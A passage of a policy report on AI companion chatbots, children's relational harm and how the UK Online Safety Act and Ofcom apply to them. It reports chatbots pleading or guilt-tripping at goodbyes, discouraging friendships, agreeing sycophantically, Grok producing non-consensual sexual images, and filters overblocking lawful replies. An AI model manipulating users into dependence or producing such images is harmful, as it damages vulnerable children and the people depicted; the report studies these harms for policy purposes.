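But isolated people may also be most at risk. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) reports lower wellbeing among people with small social networks who sought emotional support from companions. This is again a correlation, and people in distress are more likely to seek support, but it means nobody can assume the neediest users gain the most. The case that companions help is strong over an evening and reasonable over a week, but over a year it rests mainly on the idea that some support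 is better than none.

### What is known about under-18s

The trials of companionship and everyday chatbot use described above recruited adults or university students, so their results may not apply to an 11-year-old. Children at school see people their own age almost every day, which could protect them from displacement. But they are still learning what to expect from a friend, and may be more easily influenced by one that always agrees. In the MIT and OpenAI trial, older participants became slightly more dependent on the chatbot than younger ones, but it would be rash to assume that this trend extends to children.

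The most detailed recent evidence about teenagers comes from Reddit posts. Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026), in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, analysed 3,930 posts relevant to teenagers' use of AI companions. People described comfort, a chance to explore their identity and practice for real relationships. They also described emotional dependence, replacing friends with AI, and trouble at school. Knowing that the companion was artificial did not stop people from feeling guilt, grief or a sense of obligation towards it.

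These posts show that such experiences occur, but not how common they are. People whose lives a chatbot has disrupted have more reason to write about it than people who talked to one for a week and lost interest. A post relevant to teenagers may also come from an adult looking back.

### Testing a conversation that lasts for months

Many safety tests send a chatbot one message and assess its reply. This is a sensible way to find out whether the chatbot will give instructions for self-harm. This method is much less useful for detecting relational harm, because the tester doesn't see how often the chatbot gives the same kind of reply, what it has remembered, or what the person does afterwards.

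Suppose that one reply in 100 gently discourages a child from contacting a friend. A tester who reads 20 replies has an 82% chance of seeing none of these, and might well judge one acceptable if it did appear. A child who receives 50 replies a day would get about 180 such remarks a year, on average.

Developers can miss the problem in the same way. They often train models on people's ratings of short conversations, where warm chatbots are most appealing. In the UK trial, warm chatbots had lost more than half of their initial advantage in engagement after a month.

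The study of goodbyes used a simulated adult. A longer test could use a simulated child and run for weeks of simulated time with the chatbot's memory switched on. The child would have good and bad days, mention friends, make plans and try to leave. Testers would compare the chatbot's behaviour in the first and tenth weeks.

| What to measure | Warning sign |
|---|---|
| Replies to a goodbye | Guilt, pleading or a new hook to continue |
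| Replies when the child mentions friends or family | The chatbot criticises them or presents itself as better |
| Agreement in quarrels | It agrees more as the weeks pass, whatever the facts |
| Claims about itself | It says more often that it misses or needs the child |
| Replies to distress | It offers only itself and never suggests a person |

Software can already count some of these. In the MIT and OpenAI trial, Fang and colleagues used a language model to classify every reply, which let them measure rates that a test of one reply could not show. About 23% of text replies reminded people of the value of human connection. The classifier flagged 14% of the engaging voice's replies as ignoring the user's boundaries, for example by failing to notice that someone was uncomfortable or needed space, compared with 3% of text replies. Some of the difference may have come from the voice version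 interrupting people.

A simulated child can't become lonely, however, so this test would measure only what the product does. To find out how it affects people, researchers would still need to study real users and record their loneliness, sleep, time with friends and feelings when they lose access, both before and after a period of use. They should also ask separately how much people enjoy the chatbot and how much they want to return to it, since the UK trial found that the two can diverge.

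An ethics committee is unlikely to let researchers assign children to a manipulative companion chatbot for six months, but it might let them test added protections. Half of a group of children who already use a chatbot could get a version that says goodbye plainly and suggests breaks, while the other half kept the ordinary one. If the first half saw their friends more often than the second, that would be evidence that the ordinary design had been reducing the time children spent with friends.

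## Which chatbots the Online Safety Act covers

The Online Safety Act has no category for chatbots, so Ofcom has had to fit them into categories that Parliament wrote mainly for social media, search engines and pornography sites. Ofcom's *Open letter to UK online service providers regarding Generative AI and chatbots* (2024) and a shorter explainer from December 2025 describe how it does this.

### The test

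The Act covers a chatbot that is, or is part of, a user-to-user service, a search service, or a service that publishes pornographic images, video or audio.

Ofcom's explainer also states that a chatbot falls outside the Act if it meets all three of these conditions: its users can interact only with the chatbot and not with each other, it does not search several websites or databases when it answers, and it cannot generate pornographic content. A chatbot that talks to one person at a time but searches the web is still a search service. Even so, *Ofcom publishes an explainer on the regulation of AI chatbots* (2026), a summary by the law firm RPC, concludes that many standalone chatbots fall outside the Act.

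The *Online Safety Act 2023* also exempts certain types of user-to-user and search service.

A chatbot can fall under the Act if it has a button that lets users show each other its replies. Coverage does not depend on whether the firm markets the chatbot as a friend, how old its users are or how attached they become. Remembering a child's secrets or sending the first message every evening also makes no difference.

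Under section 3 of the *Online Safety Act 2023*, a service counts as user-to-user if it has a function that lets users share content, even if nobody has used it. A companion app with a public gallery would therefore qualify even while the gallery was empty. A search service must search more than one website or database, so a homework chatbot that looks things up only in one publisher's database would not seem to qualify.

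### When a chatbot's words count as a user's

Section 55 of the *Online Safety Act 2023* counts content that a user makes with "software or an automated tool" as that user's own. This applies whether the user generated the content on the social network where it appears or brought it from elsewhere. If a 15-year-old asks a chatbot for tips on extreme fasting and posts the answer on a social network, the network has the same duties as if the teenager had typed the tips. It must keep them from children if they encourage an eating disorder, but the firm whose chatbot wrote them may have no duty.

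Bots can also be users. Bird & Bird's *Does the UK Online Safety Act regulate AI* points to a rule that treats a bot as a user if it interacts with user-generated content and the service's provider does not control it. A hobbyist's bot that replies to strangers' posts on a social network would meet this definition, but the network's own chatbot would not.

Posts by a network's own chatbot can still count as user-generated content if a user asked for them. The law firm Taylor Wessing argues in *The applicability of the Online Safety Act to generative AI* that the test in section 55 is who applies the tool, not who controls it. On this reading, someone who tells the network's chatbot to write a public reply has generated that reply, even though the company runs the chatbot.

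### Why part of a conversation can fall outside

The Act can cover a chatbot without covering all of its replies. In an update on its investigation of the social network X, Ofcom (2026) explained that the duties on illegal content and on protecting children apply to a chatbot's output only if it is user-generated or is search content, which people encounter in or through search results. Those duties do not apply to a one-to-one conversation that involves neither searching the internet nor sharing with other users. If such a conversation includes pornography, the rules on age checks may still apply.

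Suppose a pupil uses a chatbot to solve a maths problem, then asks it why a friend has stopped speaking to them. If the chatbot looked up a method on several websites, its maths answer is search content. If it answers the second question from the model alone, that reply is not search content, even though it appears in the same app. Conversations about a child's feelings rarely need a web search, so the replies most relevant to relational harm are the least likely to be covered. This conclusion is an inference, but it follows closely from Ofcom's explanation.

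The Act's coverage is less clear if an app lets users share their conversations. Ofcom's update described images and videos as in scope if they "can be shared with other users of the chatbot", but a note to the same update described user-generated content as content "shared by users with each other". Under the first wording, a share button could bring every private reply under the Act, while under the second it would bring in only the replies that somebody shared. The second wording fits better with what Ofcom wrote about one-to-one conversations.

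### The test applied to eight cases

The table gives the result for each case and shows which results Ofcom has stated and which are inferences from its statements.

| Case | Does the Act apply? | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Platform of user-made characters | Yes, as a user-to-user service, and to the characters' replies | Ofcom's stated view |
| General-purpose chatbot with live web search | Yes, as a search service | Ofcom's stated view |
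| The same chatbot with no search, sharing or pornography | No | Ofcom's stated view |
| Private companion app whose maker writes all the characters | No, if it also lacks search, sharing and pornography | Inference from Ofcom's three conditions |
| Erotic companion app that generates images | Yes, it must at least check ages | Ofcom's stated view |
| Erotic companion app that only writes text | Probably not | Inference from a note to Ofcom's letter |
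| Grok inside X | Yes, for what users can share there | Ofcom's stated view |
| Grok as a separate app | Only in part; not for creating illegal images in a private chat | Ofcom's stated view |

### User-made characters

Ofcom wrote its 2024 letter after two distressing cases. An American teenager had died after developing a relationship with a chatbot based on a *Game of Thrones* character. Users of a chatbot platform had also made "virtual clones" of real people and of dead children, including the British teenagers Molly Russell and Brianna Ghey.

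In the letter, Ofcom said that a site is a user-to-user service if users can create chatbots on it and make them available to others. Everything those chatbots write or draw is user-generated content. This applies even to a private conversation, because one user made the character and another is reading what it produces. If a user-made character encourages a 13-year-old to self-harm, the platform's duties cover that reply even if nobody else sees it.

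Whether the Act covers a character can therefore depend on who wrote it. Suppose a firm offers Maya, the hill-walking nurse from the earlier example, and a customer publishes an identical Maya on the same site. Both run on the same model and could send a child the same message, and a parent reading it could not tell which Maya had sent it. Under Ofcom's letter, the Act covers the customer's Maya. The firm's own Maya seems to fall outside the main duties unless it searches the web or users can share its replies.

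A character that someone makes and keeps private probably isn't covered either, since no other user can encounter it. Taylor Wessing groups Character.AI and Replika Pro as products that let people create or personalise chatbots, but Ofcom's test would distinguish publishing a character for strangers to talk to from adjusting one's own Replika.

### The same chatbot with and without search

In Ofcom's example, a chatbot that answers a person's health question with live results from health advice websites and patient forums is a search service. AI tools that add to the results of an existing search engine are also search services, and the summaries at the top of Google's results fit that description.

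A version that cannot search would answer the same question from what the model learned in training. If it also has no sharing features and cannot make pornography, the Act does not cover it. Both versions might give a child the same dangerous advice about fasting. Only the firm whose version can search would have had to assess this risk and take steps to reduce it, even though an answer written without checking any website might well be less reliable.

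An app with a search function remains a search service even when search is switched off, so its provider must still carry out risk assessments. But Ofcom's February statement implies that the duties do not cover a reply produced without a search, whether the child turned search off or the chatbot did not use it.

### Companion apps, private and erotic

The gap is widest for private companion apps. Such an app meets all three of Ofcom's conditions for falling outside the Act if the firm writes all the characters and offers no search, sharing or pornography. Ofcom would then have no power under the Act to stop the app from repeatedly telling a child to hide their self-harm from their parents.

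A companion app outside the Act would come under it if it added a group chat in which several people could talk to the chatbot together, because Ofcom counts a service with that feature as user-to-user. One-to-one conversations with the chatbot would probably still be outside the main duties.

A note to Ofcom's letter limits the duties of pornography providers to images, video and audio. An erotic app that sends explicit pictures must therefore check ages, while one that only writes explicit messages probably doesn't have to. If the second app added a voice that read those messages aloud, the duty could apply. These conclusions about text and voice are inferences. Ofcom's shorter explainer refers simply to chatbots that cannot generate "pornographic content", which a reader could easily take to include text.

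Section 226 of the *Online Safety Act 2023*, which is used to identify the provider of a service, treats whoever makes a generating tool available as having control over what the tool produces. This makes it difficult for a firm to argue that its customers make the pictures because they write the prompts.

### Grok inside X and on its own

Grok is available both on X and as a separate service from its maker, xAI. Simmons & Simmons' *Grok, generative AI and the UK Online Safety Act* describes how people used it on X in late 2025 to make photo-realistic images that "undressed" real women and children without their consent. Users could share these images with each other on X, so X had duties to assess that risk, reduce it and take illegal images down quickly.

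Someone who made the same image in the separate Grok service would receive it in a private chat. Ofcom concluded in February that it could not investigate the creation of illegal images there. If the images were pornographic, xAI would need to check users' ages, but an adult who passed the check could still ask for an illegal image. If that adult posted the image on X, X's duties would apply to the post.

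Other laws do apply to the separate service. Since 6 February 2026 it has been an offence to create an intimate image of someone without their consent, or to ask for one, wherever the person does it. The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, is investigating whether X and xAI processed personal data lawfully and built in safeguards against harmful images. Neither law gives xAI the duties that X has under the Online Safety Act.

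### Whether the distinction makes sense

A harmful post on a social network can reach thousands of people, which is a reason to regulate sharing more strictly than private replies. But a chatbot holds a very large number of private conversations. If it had a million a day and gave a dangerous reply in one out of every 100,000, ten people a day would receive one. None of them would know about the others, and no other users would see the replies and be able to report them, as they could with a post on a social network.

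The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026) acknowledges that two chatbots with similar risks can have different protections, and that parents and regulators struggle to spot harm because the conversations are private and often last for hours. The government plans to widen the Act for this reason. Until it does, a firm can reduce its duties by removing search or sharing, even though neither feature is what makes a companion risky for a lonely child. Removing search might make very little difference to a companion app, though it would take too much away from most general-purpose chatbots.

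### What each route requires

The three routes lead to very different obligations.

| Route | Main duties |
|---|---|
| User-to-user service | Assess the risk of illegal content; establish whether children are likely to use the service and, if so, assess the risks to them; prevent and quickly remove the worst illegal content; keep the most harmful legal content from children; handle reports and complaints |
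| Search service | Assess the risk that users will encounter harmful content; take proportionate measures to reduce it; make it easy to report |
| Pornography provider | Use highly effective age checks so that children cannot normally encounter the pornography |

Ofcom's *Overview of regulated services* explains that a service in more than one category has the duties of each. A companion site with user-made characters, web search and its own erotic images would have to comply with every duty in the table.

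Ofcom can reject a risk assessment that it considers inadequate. SCL reports that Ofcom rejected Snapchat's assessment, and that Snapchat's first revision also failed to address Ofcom's concerns, particularly about how likely illegal content was to occur. Snapchat then changed the assessment significantly, and as a result must introduce a broad range of safety measures.

Some of the duties suit chatbots less well. Removing a post quickly protects everyone who has not yet seen it, but a chatbot's private reply has only one reader, who has usually read it within seconds. A moderator could remove a user-made character to protect the next user. With a general-purpose chatbot, most of the protection has to come from how the firm designs and tests it before anyone uses it.

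The pornography route is much narrower than the other two. Ofcom's *Investigation whether Itai Tech Ltd has failed to comply* (2025) concerned Undress.cc, a "nudification" site that uses AI to turn photos of clothed people into nude images. In November 2025 Ofcom fined the company £50,000 for not having highly effective age checks and £5,000 for failing to answer an information request on time. Itai Tech paid and blocked visitors with UK internet addresses, and Ofcom closed the case in January 2026.

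Ofcom fined Itai Tech £50,000 for letting children reach its site. Strong age checks would have met the company's duty even if adults had gone on using the site to make nude images of people without their consent. An erotic companion app covered only by this route must also keep children out, but the route places no duty on it regarding what the companion says to an adult who is thinking about suicide.

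### The Novi investigation

Ofcom opened its first investigation of a companion service on 15 January 2026. *Investigation into Novi Ltd’s compliance* (2026) covers Joi.com, Novi's site of AI characters. Ofcom suspects that the site lacked highly effective age assurance to keep children from pornographic content. It is also concerned that Novi may not have carried out and kept a written record of a children's access assessment, which determines whether children are likely to use a service.

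Ofcom cites sections 12 and 36 of the Act, which are in the part for user-to-user and search services. It fined Itai Tech under a different part, for pornography providers. Section 12 sets out the duties of user-to-user services to protect children, so Ofcom appears to regard Joi.com as a user-to-user service. If it is right, Novi has the wider duties too, including those on content that encourages self-harm. The investigation will not show whether a companion is allowed to encourage a child to depend on it, because Ofcom is not examining that question.

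The case was still open in June 2026, and Ofcom does not appear to have announced an outcome since.

Ofcom's *Investigation into Duplanto Ltd's compliance* (2025) was a similar case, also under section 12, about the adult site pornhaven.ai. Duplanto blocked people with UK internet addresses shortly after the duties began in July 2025. In March 2026, Ofcom closed the case because it was no longer a priority, and made no findings. The block means fewer children in the UK will see the material, though a teenager may still get in with a virtual private network, which can make a device appear to be abroad. Closing the case also leaves other companies without a decision showing how the rules apply to AI sites.

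### The X investigation

Ofcom contacted X about the Grok images on 5 January 2026 and opened a formal investigation a week later. In February, Ofcom announced a "behavioural audit" of X and of Grok on X, according to Digital Policy Alert, a site that tracks technology regulation. Ofcom's researchers were to test them during February and March using Ofcom-managed accounts and devices.

The investigation originally covered both illegal content and the protection of children. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) records that Ofcom narrowed it on 14 October. Ofcom had found that users who had not proved they were adults could still see pornography on X in certain circumstances, a problem not directly related to the reports about Grok. X changed its systems immediately, and Ofcom stopped pursuing the duties on children's risk assessments and on legal content that is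 harmful to children. Ofcom made no findings on these duties and may return to them if new information emerges.

Ofcom is still assessing whether X did enough to protect people in the UK from illegal content, including sexual images of children and intimate images shared without consent. It is no longer assessing how X protects its child users from harmful legal content, so a decision would do little to clarify what a chatbot may tell a child who confides in it.

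The problem with Grok may have continued after the investigation began. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that Grok was still generating sexualised images of people on request, even when users said those people had not consented.

In early December the case had been open for almost 11 months without a provisional decision. The Itai Tech case took about four months to reach that stage and another two to reach a final decision, but it involved a much smaller company and a simpler duty. Ofcom says it aims to publish a further update on X by the end of 2026, though even a provisional decision by then would not end the case.

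In its February update, Ofcom said that it could not investigate the separate Grok service for creating illegal images. It was still considering whether to investigate xAI over age checks for pornography, and it continued to demand answers from the company about the risks of its service. Digital Policy Alert goes too far in summarising the update as a decision that xAI was outside Ofcom's jurisdiction.

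## Extending the Act to standalone chatbots

Ofcom could investigate X over images made with Grok, but it could not investigate the separate Grok service for creating illegal images. Ministers can now close that gap without a new Act of Parliament. Section 248 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* adds section 216A to the Online Safety Act. The new section lets the Secretary of State amend almost any part of that Act by regulations, which ministers draft and Parliament approves without taking them through the stages of a bill.

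The government proposed the power in March 2026. In *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies* (2026), the two ministers explained that work with Ofcom had shown that the Online Safety Act applied unevenly to generative AI. The power took effect on 29 April, but standalone chatbots gained no new duties under the Act that day. *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime with new duties* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Osborne Clarke, concludes that the new law "only lays the groundwork" for regulating such chatbots.

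### What ministers can change

The power applies to any "AI service", meaning an internet service that can generate AI content, however small a part of the service that is. ChatGPT and Replika fit this definition, and so does a recipe website with a chatbot.

Ministers may give the providers of AI services the duties on illegal content that user-to-user and search services already have, or similar ones. These include duties to assess and reduce risks, to handle complaints, and to consider users' free expression and privacy. Regulations may also:

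- require providers to report child sexual abuse material that their services generate
- make them pay fees to Ofcom, as other regulated companies do
- let Ofcom demand information from them, investigate them and fine them
- cover services based abroad that have links with the UK
- exempt particular kinds of service.

The new duties could be stricter than those on social networks in one respect. Some of a social network's duties apply only to priority offences, such as terrorism and fraud, but ministers may extend the equivalent duties on AI services to all illegal content.

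The power also covers the use of AI services to commit or assist priority offences. For example, a fraudster might ask a chatbot to write a polite letter from a bank. The text itself may be lawful, but regulations could still require the chatbot's provider to reduce the risk of this use.

Ministers can also amend the Act's rules on bots, and they may need to, because some offences depend on a person's intention. For example, encouraging suicide is an offence only if someone intends to encourage it, but a chatbot can produce the same words without anyone intending that. Regulations could clarify whose intention counts.

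### What they cannot change

Ministers may use the power only to reduce the risk of harm from illegal AI-generated content or from the use of AI services for priority offences. They may not change the Act's definition of harm, though it already includes psychological harm. A child's dependence on a chatbot could therefore count as harm under the Act, but ministers could not use this power to address it unless it had some connection with illegal content or a priority offence.

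Lorna Woods, a law professor who advises the campaign group Online Safety Act Network, blames the choice of bill. She told Yan (2026), in *UK Seeks More Powers Under Online Safety Act to Tackle AI Harms*, that a rule about chatbots had to relate to illegal activity to fit into a crime bill, although chatbots can also harm people's mental health or become addictive. She called the result "a partial solution".

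The restriction also leaves out the Act's category of legal content that is harmful to children. Section 216A lists the duties that ministers may copy, and all of the main safety duties on the list concern illegal content or fraudulent advertising. Ministers may redefine AI services as user-to-user services, but if they did so to bring in the duties to protect children, a company could argue in court that they had used the power for a purpose Parliament did not authorise.

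Other critics think the power is too wide. Lawyers call a power to rewrite an Act by regulations a "Henry VIII" power, after the king who could make law by proclamation. Both Houses must approve the regulations but cannot amend them. Elena Abrusci, a law lecturer at Brunel University, told Yan that Parliament's supervision would be extremely limited. Woods estimated that the government's proposed powers could add about a third to the online safety regime.

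The government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2026) acknowledges the "Henry VIII nature" of the power but defends it as predictable, because the new duties must serve fixed purposes and would resemble existing ones. It also argues that ministers need to act quickly and could not write detailed duties into the bill before consulting on them. Much of this defence relies on limiting the power to those purposes, but they do not include preventing dependence, so the power is only a partial solution. Extending it to dependence would do more for children but would leave more of the law to ministers.

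### The December consultation

On 8 December 2026 the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport opened a consultation on how to use the power. Reuters' *UK plans to extend online safety law to standalone AI chatbots* (2026) reports that ministers want views on how, not whether, to close the gap, and that they propose a new category of AI services for Ofcom to oversee.

The consultation covers chatbots, generators of images, video and audio, and tools that act on a user's behalf, for example by booking a train. The News International's *UK moves to bring standalone AI chatbots under Online Safety Act* (2026) lists some companion chatbots and code generators among the services Ofcom does not currently oversee.

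Providers would have to work out how likely their service is to produce illegal content and reduce that risk. The Act's existing maximum fines would apply, so a companion firm with qualifying revenue of £20 million a year could be fined £18 million, and a company with £10 billion could be fined £1 billion.

A new category would remove some oddities in the present law. The duties on illegal content would apply to an app even if it lacked a search function or a share button. They would also cover both of the identical Mayas, one written by a firm and the other by its customer.

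The definition of an AI service is so broad that, without exemptions, the recipe website would have to assess the risk that its chatbot produces terrorist content. According to the memorandum, ministers may exempt certain types of service or set thresholds to keep the rules proportionate. A threshold based on the number of users would exempt the recipe website, but it could also exempt a small companion app whose few thousand users talk to it every night. An exemption based on what the chatbot does would distinguish better between the two.

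The consultation closes on 26 January 2027, and the government plans to lay regulations before Parliament later that year. The government will not have draft regulations ready in 2026, so section 249 of the Crime and Policing Act requires the Secretary of State to give Parliament a progress report by 31 December.

Ofcom may then need to write or revise codes and guidance before it can enforce the new duties. It could not enforce the Online Safety Act's duties on illegal content until almost 17 months after the Act became law. If Parliament approved the regulations in mid-2027 and the next stage took as long, the new duties would take effect around the end of 2028, when a child who is now 13 will be 15. Ofcom might be quicker this time, because it can adapt existing codes. But *Can the Online Safety Act be fixed?* (Smith, 2026) quotes Ofcom telling peers that it must consult, gather robust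 evidence, take account of human rights law and let companies respond to its decisions, and these requirements would apply again.

### What the proposal leaves out

The table applies the proposal to things a standalone chatbot might say to a 13-year-old. The answers are inferences from section 216A, since the regulations do not exist yet.

| What the chatbot does | Would the new duties cover it? |
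|---|---|
| Encourages the child to attempt suicide | Yes, if the rules treat the reply as an offence |
| Praises extreme fasting | Probably not, because this is usually legal |
| Tells the child to hide their self-harm from their parents | Probably not, unless it also encourages the self-harm |
| Begs the child to stay whenever they say goodnight | No |
| Takes the child's side in every quarrel for months | No |

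The second row shows that the proposal would leave a gap even for harm that a single message can cause. Unlike providers of social networks or platforms for user-made characters, the provider of a standalone chatbot would still have no duty to keep children from seeing content that encourages an eating disorder. The same duties on illegal content would apply to the customer's Maya and the firm's Maya, but the duties on legal content that is harmful to children would apply only to the customer's.

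The last two rows are examples of relational harm. Stephenson Harwood's *AI chatbots facing tighter rules under new laws*, another law firm's analysis, says the new measures are "notably limited to illegal conduct". Bennett School's *AI companions are breaking hearts. Policy hasn’t noticed* (2025) had already criticised the Online Safety Act for focusing on content when much of the risk comes from designs that make users believe a chatbot cares about them.

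The proposal could still reduce relational harm indirectly. Regulations may impose duties on a service's design so far as it relates to illegal content. If tests showed that a companion was more likely to encourage suicide after three hours of conversation than after three minutes, its maker might have to limit the length of conversations or make the chatbot less agreeable. Either change could also make a child less likely to depend on it. But if a filter could stop the illegal replies, the maker would have no duty to change anything else, and the child could keep talking to the chatbot for three hours a night.

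The government is planning separate rules on children's use of chatbots, including a ban on sexual interactions with minors and compulsory breaks for under-18s. The breaks would apply even to lawful conversations.

### Treating chatbots as products

Baroness Kidron, a crossbench peer who founded the children's charity 5Rights, wanted the Crime and Policing Bill to go much further. Lord Clement-Jones said her amendments would create offences for supplying chatbots that produce harmful material, outlaw coercive design and make senior executives personally liable (Parallel Parliament, *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, 2026). Figueiredo (2026) reports in *Creation of criminal offense for unsafe AI chatbots gets UK lawmakers’ backing* that companies would have had to assess and reduce risks, with up to five years in prison for breaches.

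A ban on coercive design could have applied to a companion chatbot whose messages beg a child to stay, even if the content of every message was lawful. A court would have had to decide when persuasion becomes coercion, which is difficult when the messages only sound hurt that the user is leaving.

According to Parallel Parliament, Kidron also objected that the government's alternative did not define a chatbot and gave families nowhere to turn when one had trapped their child. Section 216A now defines an AI service, though not a chatbot. Regulations could require companies to handle complaints, but nothing in the section suggests that Ofcom would start ruling on individual cases.

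On 18 March 2026 the House of Lords backed both Kidron's amendments and the government's power, agreeing to the latter by 83 votes to 64, according to UK Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill* (2026). The Commons rejected her amendments, and on 16 April peers voted by 121 to 115 not to insist on them, according to UK Parliament's record of that division. Insisting would have sent the amendments back to the Commons, which could have rejected them again.

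The argument behind the amendments was that a chatbot is a product. Walsh, director of the Online Safety Act Network, wrote in *Tech companies must be criminally liable for harmful chatbots* that developers should have to prove a chatbot is safe before selling it, as makers of toys, kitchen appliances and cars do. She said 43 other organisations supported the change. According to Beyond the Vote (2026), the Conservative MP Caroline Dinenage compared chatbots to aircraft in the Commons and asked why the government had chosen to respond to harm afterwards instead of preventing it through design.

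The idea returned in November, when 52 MPs and peers called for shops to stop selling AI chatbot toys until they had been proved safe, as Mortimer (2026) reports in *UK Government Urged to Pull AI Teddies From Shelves*. In a test, one toy had repeated a tester's request for a child to jump off a balcony. Nine days earlier, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) had listed ten gaps in AI regulation, including safety evidence before release, independent checks of companies' safety claims, and liability. The MPs on the committee were mainly concerned with the most capable models, so rules based on their list might not cover a small companion app that runs on an older model.

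The Product Regulation and Metrology Act 2025 lets ministers make safety rules for tangible products. They could use it to set rules for an AI teddy, but they would need a different law to require the same of an app that a child downloads, because the app is not tangible. This applies even if the app runs on the same model as the teddy and allows the same conversations.

Osborne Clarke explains that the Crime and Policing Act already makes it an offence to make or supply tools for creating sexual images of children or intimate images of people without their consent. The offences apply to companies as well as individuals. Those tools have an illegal purpose, but most companion chatbots can both comfort a child and make that child dependent, so a safety test would have to measure how much they do of each.

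Testing a chatbot before release would also be harder than testing a kettle, because a chatbot behaves differently with each user and its maker may replace the model several times a year. A trial of whether children become dependent could take months, and the version tested might no longer be on sale by the end. A more practical rule would require tests of particular behaviour before each major update, such as how a chatbot responds when a user says goodbye. Researchers would look for slower effects after release.

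### Whether the Act is working

Extending the Online Safety Act is worthwhile only if the Act changes what companies do. On 3 November 2026 Baroness Keeley, who chairs the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee, told witnesses that Ofcom's October report showed no significant change in children's exposure to harmful content nine months after the duties to protect children took effect. She asked whether the Act could still achieve its aims or needed fundamental reform.

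Three witnesses who had helped shape the Act defended its basic approach. Sir Jeremy Wright, a former culture secretary, replied that harms were multiplying, so a lack of change might mean the Act was only just keeping pace with them. He also thought Ofcom could use its powers more effectively. Woods pointed to the delay in bringing in the codes and said enforcement was only beginning. Damian Collins, who chaired the committee that examined the draft bill, said Ofcom was interpreting its powers too narrowly.

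Wright's explanation is plausible but hard to test. Children's exposure could stay the same because the Act prevented as much harm as new services added, or because it prevented none, and a national average cannot show which. Comparing services that adopted Ofcom's measures with similar ones that did not would be more informative. Woods's explanation is easier to test because it implies that exposure will fall as enforcement increases. It will be much less convincing if exposure has not fallen after another two or three years.

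Ofcom's chair, Sir Ian Cheshire, had made a similar argument to MPs on the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee on 20 October (*The work of Ofcom*, 2026). He said that Ofcom had to write its codes before it could judge companies against them, and that the next phase would be about changing companies' behaviour. He wanted to publish measures of progress and was willing to ask the government for more powers. He also said that online safety would need more resources, particularly because of the planned ban on social media for under-16s. Chatbots would add to that work, although regulations could make AI companies help pay for it.

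The October finding is weak evidence about what the Act would do for chatbots. It mostly concerns a period when the Act placed no duties on standalone chatbot companies, and these companies control their products more directly than social networks do. A social network has to find harmful posts among millions written by its users, while a chatbot company can train its model to avoid harmful replies and check each reply before the user sees it, although users can still find ways around these safeguards.

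Collins told peers that the Act requires companies to look for illegal content themselves, and that Ofcom had denied this in its written evidence. Acting only on complaints would do little good with a chatbot, because a private reply has only one reader, who has already seen it by the time they complain. Regulations that copied the existing duty without settling this disagreement could let companies wait until the harm had happened.

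### Free expression and privacy

Smith notes that critics accuse the Act of making companies remove too much, discouraging small, low-risk forums, invading privacy and putting age checks on too much material. *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026), written for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank, makes a related criticism of US bills. Ambrose argues that many of them simply apply ineffective social media rules, such as age verification and content restrictions, to chatbots, and instead favours parental controls, industry standards and safeguards against documented harms.

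An overcautious chatbot would refuse to answer lawful questions. Suppose chatbots give a million replies about suicide, of which 100 illegally encourage it. A filter that blocked 99% of the illegal replies and 1% of the lawful ones would stop 99 illegal replies and about 10,000 lawful ones. The blocked lawful replies might include answers to a nurse, a novelist or a 15-year-old who wants to talk.

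These numbers are invented, and a company could rewrite a doubtful reply instead of blocking it. But the threat of a large fine gives companies a strong reason to block too much, and the Act's duty to consider free expression is a weaker incentive not to. Ofcom could reduce overblocking by asking companies to report how often they refuse lawful requests as well as how often illegal replies get through.

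The effect on privacy depends on which duty a company is trying to meet. It can keep illegal content out of the chatbot's replies by checking them automatically as the model produces them, without anyone reading the conversation. But to stop people from using the chatbot for fraud or other priority offences, it may have to examine what users write, look for patterns over many days and keep records. People who have told a chatbot something they never told another person would have the most reason to object to this monitoring.

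Monitoring for dependence would be more intrusive still. A company can identify an illegal reply without knowing anything about the user, but it can detect dependence only by tracking how often someone talks to the chatbot, what they say about their friends and how they react when a conversation ends. Rules on design would avoid much of this monitoring. For example, a rule against chatbots begging users to stay would protect children without requiring companies to find out which of them were lonely.

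## Age limits on romantic companion chatbots

The proposed duties on illegal content would protect chatbot users of every age, while a separate government plan would bar under-18s from some chatbots. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) announced the plan on 15 June 2026 in a press release, *Social media to be banned for under-16s in landmark government move* (2026). Most of the release was about the social media ban, which would cover Snapchat, TikTok, YouTube, Instagram, Facebook and X but not messaging services such as WhatsApp.

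"Romantic companion" chatbots, "designed to simulate sexual relationships or roleplay with users", would have to enforce a minimum age of 18. Other chatbots would have to restrict "similar intimate functionalities" for under-18s.

The chatbot My AI is part of Snapchat, so a 14-year-old who lost Snapchat under the social media ban would probably lose My AI too, but could still use ChatGPT.

### What the limit would cover

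The official documents describe the limit in different ways. *Growing up in the online world* (2026), a progress statement that DSIT presented to Parliament in June, applies its ban to services "whose primary purpose is to provide sexual relationships to their users". Children could still use general-purpose chatbots, but anyone who wanted features that "enable sexually explicit interaction" would have to prove they were over 18. In the foreword, Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, referred more narrowly to features "specifically designed" for such interaction.

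These differences could decide which products the rules cover. The press release uses the word "romantic", but the test in the progress statement is about sex. A chatbot boyfriend that says "I love you" but never says anything sexual is a romantic companion in the ordinary sense, yet it might fall outside the ban. The words "specifically designed" could also exclude many cases. If ChatGPT wrote an explicit scene because a filter failed, OpenAI could argue that it had not designed ChatGPT to do so.

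DSIT's full response in July, *Growing up in the online world* (2026), left the detailed definitions to later regulations. It added that chatbots would have to make under-18s take regular breaks, with experts advising on how long and how frequent. Chatbots typically used for business or customer service would be exempt.

Even a narrow age limit would cover text-only erotic apps, which the existing duty to check ages probably misses.

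### The legal power and the timetable

Section 70 of the Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act 2026 adds section 214A to the Online Safety Act, which lets ministers make regulations requiring companies to prevent or restrict children's access to particular internet services or features of them. Ministers choose the age, and both Houses of Parliament must approve the regulations. The regulations can also limit how long children use a service, which could allow ministers to make breaks compulsory.

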